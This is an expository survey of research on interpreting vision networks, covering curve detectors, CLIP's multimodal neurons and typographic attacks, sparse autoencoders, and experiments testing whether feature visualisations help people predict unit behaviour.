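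Many researchers doubted the first claim. Some thought that vision networks responded mainly to texture or to patterns too faint for people to notice, and that units with an apparent meaning were often misread. The group therefore chose a test case halfway between edge detectors, which almost everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or faces, which many do not. Module 3b has a family of units that seem to respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these units really do detect curves, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, give much of the detail:

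1. Images optimised for these units always show curves, even with a term that rewards differences between the images.
2. The photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves at its preferred angle. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flatter curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. Simple drawings of curves also work. The best ones raise the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset, whatever the colour or brightness, whereas straight lines and sharp corners have much less effect.
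4. When the researchers rotate a photograph, the response of one unit fades as that of the next unit in the family grows. Together the units cover the full circle.
5. The incoming weights make sense. A curve unit receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation.
6. Later units that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve units in the way one would expect.
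7. The researchers could set all the weights by hand and get similar behaviour. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the artificial units approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and angles.

Only the first argument requires an optimised image of the curve unit itself, so the others would still support the case without it. The arguments are not completely independent, though. Interpreting the incoming and outgoing weights requires already knowing what the connected units respond to, and the group learned much of that from the same optimised images and photographs.

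Cammarata also labelled more than 800 image patches by hand for one unit, number 379, without seeing how strongly each patch activated it. The patches that activated it strongly were reliably curves. But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the patches that activated it weakly contained no curve that Cammarata could see.

To judge how much this matters, the team multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 that occurs once counts for five times as much as an activation of 1 that occurs a hundred times. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's total output. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake.

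They had some evidence for the labelling errors. For each patch, they multiplied the activations in the previous layer by their weights into unit 379, which shows how much each earlier unit contributed, and then optimised an image for that combination. These images often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They also used this method to check whether the unit was really a clock detector, since many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks. The images again pointed to curves. But if the earlier units are themselves curve detectors, an image optimised for them will contain curves, so this check depends on interpreting the earlier layer correctly.

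The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or radius could move a unit's activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues call the units fragile and suspect that changing individual pixels would have a larger effect. A unit can be a real curve detector and still respond strongly to certain patterns of static.

The Circuits group found some features that nobody had thought to look for, including a family of units in the early layers that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth shading on the other. These units help to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. At a higher level, Olah and colleagues traced separate pathways for dogs' heads facing left and facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and both feed units that respond to a head facing either way. They had expected something cruder, since eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement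 might have been enough to classify a dog. In 2020 they had not yet tested this account by editing the weights, so the evidence for the dog circuit was weaker than for the curves.

There was even less evidence that different networks learn the same features, and the group called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in three other convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50) and a few such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places.

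### Spider-Man, piggy banks and written labels

GoogLeNet has a unit that responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them. CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, has units that respond to a much wider range of images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one that responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders and an image of the word "spider". The paper calls such units multimodal, after neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs of a particular person, drawings of that person and their written name.

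Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across the Spider-Man unit while looking through dataset examples, not optimised images, according to the article's list of contributions. The team then examined the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image side using optimised images, dataset examples, and pictures of English words, which showed which words activated each unit most. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 units to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and 6% remained unclear. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure runs from 64% to 88%.

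Ordinary feature visualisation handles such units badly, because it tends either to mix a face, a logo and a word into one nonsensical picture or to show only one of them. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the optimiser towards one theme at a time. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of an earlier layer to tell images of the theme, such as faces, from ordinary images, and then maximised

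f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) stands for the earlier activations, f turns them into the activation of the target unit, w holds the classifier's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gradient in the second term filters out earlier activations that are irrelevant to the unit. If an activation is typical of faces but doesn't affect the target unit, its entry in the gradient is zero, so raising it doesn't increase the second term.

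Even a good image of what activates a unit most strongly leaves out its weaker responses. The team labelled about 650 images for a unit that responds to Donald Trump. When the unit's activation was above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to him, but at lower levels the unit also responded to associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the network was learning to read. When the team found that it used written words to classify images, he suggested using words to try to fool it. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* gives the example of a finance unit that responds both to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. If the unit contributes to the piggy-bank class, writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog should push the network towards "piggy bank", and it did. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously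 known only from humans* mentions that a handwritten note was enough to make CLIP take an apple for an iPod.

To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues printed a word eight times, at fixed positions, on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Without the words, a simple classifier built on CLIP's activations labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly. They counted an attack as a success if the classifier ranked the intended wrong class first only after the words were added.

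| Text on the photograph | Intended wrong class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The article reports a best result of 97%, slightly higher than any in this list. In one example, the network gave "chihuahua" a probability of 17.5% for a photograph of a chihuahua. With the word "pizza" across the photograph, the probability of "chihuahua" fell to 1.5% and that of "pizza" was 83.7%.

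The attacks with "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs came from studying individual units. This is some of the strongest evidence that units have meanings, because the meaning of a unit led to a surprising and correct prediction about ordinary photographs. The attacks with "shark" and "pizza", however, came from trying short class names one after another, so an attacker doesn't need to know anything about the units. The images of words also probably did more than the optimised images to reveal which text would work.

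### Cats, foxes and cars

Unit 55 in module 4e of GoogLeNet is the standard example of a problem for this view. *Feature Visualization* describes it as responding to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, and *Zoom In* as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. No single concept covers either list, and such a unit is called polysemantic.

Olah and colleagues argue that the unit responds to cats and cars as separate patterns, rather than to something they share, such as the resemblance between eyes and headlights. Some of the optimised images contain a whole cat's head with its whiskers and others shiny metal bodywork, which would be odd if the unit responded only to a pair of bright circles. Optimisation is useful here because it can produce the two patterns separately.

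Polysemantic units make it hard to read circuits from the weights. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Similar shapes don't fully explain why these units have several meanings. In module 4c, Olah and colleagues found a car unit that takes input from window detectors in the upper part of its field and wheel detectors in the lower part. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this superposition saves units, with little drawback as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

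Some units in CLIP are stranger, and respond to several things that seem to be linked by a superficial resemblance. Goh and colleagues list one unit for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They could not rule out coincidence, but such a unit might also be left over from an early stage of training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart.

Defenders of this view reply to the difficulty by saying that single units are the wrong thing to visualise. Suppose one unit's activation is the evidence for a cat plus the evidence for a car, and a second unit's activation is the evidence for a cat alone. A photograph of a cat might give activations of 3 and 3, and a photograph of a car 3 and 0. The first unit looks polysemantic, but subtracting the second activation from the first gives 0 for the cat and 3 for the car. This difference is a direction across the two units, and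 the optimiser can maximise it as easily as a single unit's activation.

Choosing the direction is difficult. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions were often interpretable, though less often than single units, and acknowledged that it was almost entirely unclear how to find the meaningful ones. The problem was still open in 2021. OpenAI noted that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but the team could not find a San Francisco unit and supposed that the information lay in a direction or in some more complicated arrangement.

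### Finding directions with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions from the activations themselves. One common version computes

z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b

where x is the list of activations at one position in the network, and W₁, W₂ and b are learned. The list z is usually much longer than x, but TopK keeps only its k largest entries and sets all the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights until x̂, the reconstruction, is close to x. Each entry of z is then a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction.

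The limit on active features separates the meanings. In the example above, the cat photograph gave (3, 3) and the car photograph gave (3, 0). If (1, 1) is the cat direction and (1, 0) is the car direction, each photograph needs only one active feature, with a value of 3. If the directions are the original units, the cat photograph needs two. When k is 1, training will therefore favour the cat and car directions.

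Curve detectors were a good test for sparse autoencoders because so much was already known about them. The known curve-detecting units in module 3b of InceptionV1 leave gaps at certain angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found new curve features, some of which fall in these gaps, so the family of curve detectors was more complete than the individual units had suggested.

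A larger study, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), covers three vision transformers: one trained with labels, one from CLIP and one from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer and annotated about 6,600 features by hand. They and 16 people from outside the field also rated features and raw units without knowing which was which, and both groups found the features clearer in every layer. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits inside a single patch. One in a later layer responds to the foreheads of many animals. The second layer contains curve detectors that together cover all angles, as GoogLeNet does, although the architectures are very different. This is much better evidence for recurring features than the Circuits group had in 2020.

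The study also found that features, besides being easier for people to name, account for a network's output better than units do. The test used the most important features or units in each layer for a given class and measured what share of the class score they could account for, averaged over selections of different sizes. With the best selection method, features accounted for 94.1% of the score in the transformer trained with labels and units for 61.4%. For DINOv2 the figures were 85.1% and 42.8%, and for CLIP 82.3% and 32.4%. The test does not check whether the names are right, since a wrongly named feature would have scored just as well.

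### Describing features without optimised images

Naming thousands of features by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly leave it to language models. They usually show the model the photographs that activate a feature most and ask what the photographs have in common, which raises the problem of the bird on the branch again. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, tried a method that needs no photographs. They used systems in which a vision encoder passes its output to a language model, such as Google's Gemma 3. They fed the encoder a blank white image, added one feature's direction to the activations at every position in a middle layer, and asked the language model to describe the image. Since the image was blank, any specific content in the description should come from the added feature. Random directions of the same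 length produced much worse descriptions.

The reasoning is the same as for optimised images, but the intervention is inside the network instead of in the pixels. To score a description, the team had an image generator draw it and measured how often the result activated the feature more than a random photograph did. A useless description would score about 0.5. On Gemma 3, descriptions from steering alone scored 0.675. Descriptions based on the five photographs that activated the feature most, with the active regions highlighted, scored 0.791. Combining the two methods, by adding the feature while the model saw the photographs, scored 0.838.

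Steering alone is therefore the weaker method on average, but it makes different mistakes. The team examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active regions. In 125 of them, steering described a background, while the description based on the highlighted photographs named an animal. For one feature, the photographs suggested a bird perched among blossoms, whereas steering gave a dense tangle of thin branches with dark berries. When the team covered everything outside the active patches, the number of such cases fell from 125 to 23. Most of these errors therefore came from showing the language model too much of the photograph, and cropping fixes them without any intervention in the network.

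Neither of these recent studies relies on optimised images to explain its features. The 2025 study shows the patch, the whole image and the class that activate a feature most, and describes showing only top-activating images as common in work on vision. Time is probably one reason. VITAL needs two minutes or more for an internal unit, so pictures of 6,600 features would take over nine days on one machine, whereas steering requires a single pass through the network for each feature. Reliability may be another reason, since Goh and colleagues had already struggled to get feature visualisation to work on the largest CLIP models and could not say why. However, EnergyDPS still makes optimised images for features of this kind.

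## The view that the images say little about ordinary behaviour

An optimised image can activate a unit strongly, but in a different way from a photograph. A unit for cats might respond to paws and whiskers in photographs, and to an unrelated mixture of textures in the optimised image. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, argue that something like this happens in an ordinary network. They also prove that even a perfect optimised image can leave most of a unit's behaviour undetermined.

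### Cat pictures and cat photographs

If an optimised picture of a cat explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as cat photographs do on the way to the output. Geirhos and colleagues turned this idea into a sanity check, a simple test that any trustworthy method should pass. They applied it to InceptionV1, using pictures that the standard 2017 method produced for the network's class logits. They chose the logits because each one is supposed to detect a known class, unlike units in hidden layers.

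Each image produces a long list of activations in every layer. The check compares two such lists by Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations in each list by size and then correlates the ranks. The result is 1 if both lists have the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. In each layer the researchers calculated the average correlation for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class (s)
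- two photographs of different classes (d)
- a photograph and an optimised picture of the same class (v).

The normalised similarity is then

(v − d) / (s − d)

The normalised similarity is 1 if the optimised pictures match photographs of their class as well as those photographs match one another, and 0 if they match no better than photographs of something else do. Suppose that in some layer the similarity is 0.30 between photographs of the same class (s), 0.20 between photographs of different classes (d), and 0.21 between the optimised pictures and photographs of their class (v). The normalised similarity is then (v − d) / (s − d) = 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1.

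The first convolution alone produces 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 activations per image, and the researchers counted 138 layers and sub-layers. They estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years, so they picked ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each and compared only a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The normalised similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a generated cat picture was about as close to a cat photograph as a pizza photograph would be. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

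Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good picture may differ from photographs in the early layers, but they expect it to match them in the middle and later layers. In many of the middle layers it did not. The rise in similarity in the late layers is only weak evidence in favour of the pictures. A class logit is a weighted sum of the activations just before it, so any picture that raises the logit must produce activations there that favour the class, whatever happened in earlier layers.

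### Objections to the check

A reviewer asked whether the pictures failed only because they look unlike the training photographs. To test this, the team recalculated s and d with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only things outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, photographs of the same class still resembled each other far more than the optimised pictures resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

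This control is less decisive than it seems, because both photographs in each pair came from the same unfamiliar collection. Comparing an ImageNet-V2 photograph with an ImageNet photograph of the same class would have been closer to the original check. Geirhos and colleagues also leave open the possibility that optimised pictures are much further from ordinary photographs than NINCO's images are.

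That possibility is plausible, since optimised images often produce activations beyond the range of photographs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an image optimised for a computer model of a face-responsive area in the human brain activated the modelled area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The paper warns that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

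Defenders of feature visualisation want optimisation to leave out the road under a wheel, so they could object that the check penalises pictures for this omission. Photographs of cars share roads as well as wheels, and the shared roads help to make s larger than d. A picture of wheels without a road will therefore score below 1 even if it shows exactly what the unit detects. This could explain a middling score, but a picture containing the right wheels should still score well above 0 in the layers that respond to wheels.

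Geirhos and colleagues point out that the reverse error is also possible. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but would mislead anyone who took the unit for a cow detector. The researchers therefore treat passing the check as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

The calculation has weaknesses too. It weights every activation in a layer equally, including those that don't affect the class in question, so the score doesn't show whether the mismatch is in the activations that do. Dividing by s − d can also magnify small errors. The team dropped the few layers where this gap was below 0.01, but with a gap of 0.02, a change of 0.01 in v still changes the score by 0.5.

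The evidence is also narrow. It comes from ten classes in one 2014 network and from one visualisation method. The pictures were made only for units in the last layer, whereas most of the interesting claims about curves, fur and dogs' heads concern hidden units. An image made for a curve detector in module 3b passes through far fewer layers, and the class pictures don't show whether it takes the same route through them as a photograph of a curve. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ in other networks.

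### What a maximum reveals about a function

A unit's activation is a function of the image. At best, activation maximisation finds the image for which this function is highest, and running it in reverse finds the image for which it is lowest. These two images do not determine the unit's activation for any other image, just as a country's highest and lowest points do not determine the altitude of a particular town.

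This is true even of very simple functions. Take an image with a single pixel x, whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and two possible units:

f₁(x) = 0.04x + 1.92 max(0, x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1.96x − 1.92 max(0, x − 0.5)

Both functions rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so feature visualisation gives black for the lowest activation and white for the highest in each case. At x = 0.5, however, f₁ is 0.02 and f₂ is 0.98. Someone who has seen only the extremes must guess the same activation at x = 0.5 for both units, and will be wrong by at least 0.48 for one of them. Each function needs only one rectification step, so a tiny neural network can compute it.

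The general result uses the same idea. Scale the pixels and activations to run from 0 to 1, and write

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

for the two extreme images of a unit f and its activations on them. Let D be any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of the whole function. The researchers measure the error of D by its largest mistake on any possible image. One rule is always available, which is to predict a value halfway between f_min and f_max for every image. Its error is never more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2.

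Their first theorem is that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule D and every neural network function f, there is another neural network function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) for which the largest mistake is at least

(f′_max − f′_min)/2

The proof uses two functions much like f₁ and f₂, but each is flat over half of the interval, which widens the gap between them at the midpoint to the full range. Any single prediction there must be at least half the range away from one of the two values. A second theorem covers the easier task of deciding whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At the midpoint, the right answer is "minimum" for one function and "maximum" for the other, so any rule must be wrong about one of them.

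The researchers then asked how much an observer must already know about a function to predict its behaviour from its extremes. In the table, "yes" means that prediction works for every function of that kind.

| What the observer already knows about the function | Can the observer approximate its value? | Can the observer tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
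| It is a neural network, even one with the lowest possible average error in training | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex, so that it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No |
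| It is a weighted sum with only one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Convexity helps a little, reducing the unavoidable error in the proof from half the range to a quarter. A limit, L, on the function's rate of change helps more. Suppose a function is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If L is 1.2, the function must be between 0.4 and 0.6 at the midpoint, because it can rise by at most 0.6 in each half. If L is 2, it can take any value from 0 to 1 there. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks which resist adversarial examples tend to have a lower rate of change, so their visualisations should be more reliable.

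It may seem odd that even a weighted sum of several pixels is unpredictable. The reason is that limiting the brightness of each pixel hides the sizes of the weights. Consider two units with two pixels:

g₁ = 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01

g₂ = 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99

The functions g₁ and g₂ both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. But g₁ depends almost entirely on the first pixel, and g₂ almost entirely on the second. When both pixels are white, g₁ is 0.99 and g₂ is 0.01.

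Erhan and colleagues limit the norm of the whole image, which avoids this problem because the best image then shows how much each pixel matters. Geirhos and colleagues concede that regularisation could make such functions predictable. The theorems therefore concern unconstrained maxima, and practical methods with constraints may be more informative, at least for very simple units.

### How much the theorems rule out

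The theorems show that an observer could always be wrong, but not how often observers are wrong about units in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce. They leave open how often it does, because answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn.

The error measure is also severe because it takes the worst mistake over all possible images, including every kind of static. A rule that was wrong only about static would fail this test but still be useful for photographs.

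The theorems also give no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images. Two functions can agree on the five photographs that activate them most and differ on very similar ones, so the argument also applies to dataset examples, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. The theorems do refute the idea that one could work out how a unit behaves from an optimised image alone. The 2017 article on feature visualisation did not claim this, and said the technique needed to be combined with other tools.

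The theorems also allow for people sometimes making correct predictions from optimised images, as participants did with MACO's pictures, because a person's way of reading an image may happen to be right for that unit. Geirhos and colleagues argue that there is always another possible unit with the same image for which that reading would be wrong, and that observers have no known way to tell in advance which of the two they are looking at. But this matters little in practice if training rarely produces the second kind of unit.

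Geirhos and colleagues also tested a prediction suggested by the theory, that units which behave more like a weighted sum should be easier to interpret. They took 84 units of InceptionV1 for which an earlier experiment had measured how well people could interpret them. Starting from photographs that activated each unit strongly, they raised the activation further over 512 steps and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next, since the gradient of a weighted sum does not turn. Units whose gradient turned less at the start were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relationship weakened when they included later steps, and a second measure, based on how far the search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call this very preliminary evidence.

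### Newer methods and the check

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method should run the sanity check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the activation of the target and h(x) is the list of activations in an early layer. The second term keeps the changed image close to the original photograph in that layer. The program also applies the same random crops and noise to both images, so that the comparison stays fair.

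Conventional feature visualisation again did badly on the check. The accentuated photographs did better than real ones, because their activations correlated more strongly with those of real photographs of the class than the real photographs' activations did with one another. This can happen when an image's activations lack the variation peculiar to individual photographs. If half the variation in each photograph's activations is common to the class and half is peculiar to that photograph, two photographs have a correlation of 0.5, but an image with only the common half has a correlation of about 0.71 with each of them.

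The good score is largely due to the starting point. An unaltered photograph of the class would score about 1, and the penalty keeps the new image close to its photograph. The score also depends on the penalty's strength, λ. When λ was zero, the images behaved more like conventional visualisations, and when it was very large, they scored well in early layers but worse in later ones.

*Feature Accentuation* also shows how a convincing picture can mislead. When its method altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the "school bus" logit, bus-like features appeared, although that logit was among those the original photograph suppressed most. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The paper proposes covering the parts of the picture that contributed little to the activation in the original photograph. It also acknowledges that revealing a network's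 reliance on an irrelevant feature may require changing the photograph more than the penalty allows.

No published work appears to apply the check to a method from 2025 or 2026. Görgün and colleagues evaluated VITAL in other ways, including a related test that plotted a network's last-hidden-layer activations for real and optimised images of five dog breeds. The real photographs formed five separate clusters. The images from the 2017 method all fell on a single point outside these clusters, whereas VITAL's fell in the middle of the correct ones. This is consistent with the claim that networks process conventional optimised images abnormally, but the plot reduces one late layer to two dimensions and omits the earlier layers, where the mismatch in the check was worst.

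VITAL might pass the check because it matches activations to those of real photographs, but it could also fail because its sorting discards the activations' positions, which the check takes into account. The realistic pictures from EnergyDPS, the 2026 method that uses a diffusion model, would probably help, but they would not rule out the problem of the cow and the grass.

Research on another kind of optimised image supports the idea that a network can reach the same output in more than one way. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) starts with a white canvas and changes it sparsely until an encoder's output vector is close to that of a target, though people do not see the target in the result. The paper also blended the white canvas, the optimised image and a real photograph of the target into one another in small steps, and measured how close each blend came to the target.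 The similarity did not always change in one direction, which suggests that the optimised image is not just a faint version of the photograph. However, the experiment blends pixels and does not compare activations layer by layer.

### Forming hypotheses and confirming them

On their conference poster, Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploration and for generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. An optimised image can suggest what a unit might detect, but confirming the suggestion requires a separate test that could prove it wrong.

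The CLIP team tested what it had inferred from the finance unit by putting dollar signs on photographs. The Google team's explanation for the arms in its dumbbell images remained a hypothesis.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its accuracy hardly changes. They advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on such visualisations.

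They also recommend always combining optimised images with other evidence, including dataset examples. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass the sanity check by definition, since the network processes them like any others. They can still mislead, because the bird and the branch appear together and either could be what activates the unit. Zhou and colleagues identify another problem with choosing photographs by a minimum activation. If strong activations are rare, most of the chosen photographs are only just above the threshold, and a slight change in the threshold can replace many of them.

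Some recent work supplements the evidence from photographs by intervening on the feature. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the prompts for describing a feature contain a strongly activating image, a map of where the feature is active, and two reconstructions of the image, one with the feature turned down and one with it turned up. If turning the feature up in a photograph of a bird adds branches without changing the bird, the feature probably responds to branches. But the quality of this evidence depends on the reconstruction, which may introduce details of its own.

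## Whether the images help people predict a unit

Someone who knows what a unit responds to should be able to guess which of two new photographs will activate it more. If an optimised image conveys this knowledge, people who have seen it should guess better than people who haven't. A research group in Tübingen used this idea in a series of experiments to test the two views directly.

### Choosing between two photographs

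Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested channels of InceptionV1. For each channel, a participant saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. After each choice, the participant learned whether it was correct.

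The reference images were either optimised images, made with the 2017 method, or photographs from ImageNet. The team had intended the photographs as a simple baseline, but they helped participants more than the optimised images did. The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with vision networks, and the second had 23, including 13 laypeople.

| Experiment | Channels | No reference images | Optimised images | Photographs |
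|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, nine strong and nine weak references | 45 | close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Second, nine strong and nine weak references | 80 | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Second, one strong reference | 80 | not tested | 64% | 73% |

In the first experiment, participants were also more confident with photographs and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Laypeople did about as well as experts. The team had picked nine of the 45 channels for their legible pictures, and accuracy on these was only slightly higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. So the published pictures are probably not much more helpful than those of randomly chosen channels.

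One objection is that the photographs have an unfair advantage because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how networks handle natural images, and that defenders of optimisation had considered it a strength that the method doesn't rely on natural images. This is a reasonable defence of the task, but the 92% score still doesn't measure understanding. If the reference photographs and the correct answer all show a bird on a branch, a participant can choose correctly without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

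The optimised images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the team stopped the search at the activation level the photographs produced, the images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable content. Legible patterns therefore appeared only at activations well above that level, which may be one reason the optimised images are a poor guide to how the channels respond to photographs.

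### Covering part of a photograph

Reviewers and audiences of the first study suggested testing whether people learn what causes a unit's response. Optimised images should have an advantage here, because they are supposed to show the cause without the things that usually appear with it, such as a wheel without the road. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of photographs that strongly activate a unit. They covered part of each copy with a square 90 pixels wide, filled with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

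The experiment used 18 units of InceptionV1 and five groups of 50 online workers. The group without reference images was right 60% of the time, and the group with optimised images was right 67% of the time (68% in the paper's abstract). The other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. One saw photographs, another saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, and the third saw five photographs and four optimised images.

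Any kind of help thus raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, and optimised images were not significantly better than the other kinds. This gain is less impressive than it seems, because two simple rules that require no knowledge of the unit each give 63% accuracy. One is to always choose the copy in which the main object is easier to see, and the other is to always choose the copy whose square hides the more uniform area.

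Two of the researchers did the same task and scored only one to six points higher than the workers, so carelessness alone does not explain the workers' scores. But the task is crude, because a large square can hide the wheel and some of the road at once. For some photographs, the two positions also had similar effects on the activation, and accuracy tended to be higher when the effects differed more. A finer test might therefore distinguish better between the kinds of help.

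The photographs also lost the clear lead they had in the first task. Perhaps they had led partly because the reference photographs resembled the correct answer overall. Resemblance helps less when both options are copies of the same photograph.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

These results all come from a network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 online workers. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

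People's accuracy with photographs was about 80% for all nine networks, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. There were reasons to expect better results from larger networks, which have room to give each feature its own unit, and from networks trained on more data, which make decisions more like those of people. Photographs also helped people more than optimised images did in every network where the team tested both. The team made no optimised images for vision transformers, because one step in the existing procedure seemed hard to justify.

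The team made the optimised images with the 2017 method, adjusting the number of steps and the diversity term for each network. Since that method works poorly on many later architectures, some of the low scores may be due to the method rather than the units. In support of this, optimised images became significantly more helpful when the team used a version of the ResNet-50 network trained to resist adversarial examples, as Geirhos and colleagues' theory would predict, though they were still far less helpful than photographs.

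The most damaging result for both kinds of explanation came when the team made the test photographs slightly less extreme. The two photographs in each test had previously been among the most extreme in the whole dataset. For ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method, the team also drew them from less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more than 99 in 100 others do. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with optimised images.

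The 82% in the earlier experiment is therefore an upper limit that applies to the easiest cases. About 12,800 of ImageNet's training photographs lie above the 99th percentile, and the optimised images barely helped even at the edge of that group. This is roughly what we would expect from Geirhos and colleagues' argument about maxima, but it is also a reason not to rely on the top few photographs.

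Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair. If a unit responded very strongly to cats and moderately to cars, the reference images would show cats while the test photograph would show a car. They looked for a separate peak at the top of the distribution of activations but found only a single peak with a smooth tail. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because responses to cats and cars can overlap enough to form one peak.

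### Replacing the participants with a similarity score

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 US dollars. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that does the same task by comparing images using DreamSim, a measure trained to match people's judgements of how alike two images look.

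For each test photograph, the program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the correct photograph and Δ₋ for the other. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

where α is a constant that sets how confident the program is. Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the other photograph 0.35 and 0.40. Then Δ₊ is 0.30 and Δ₋ is −0.05. If α were 10, p would be about 0.97. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such choices for the same unit.

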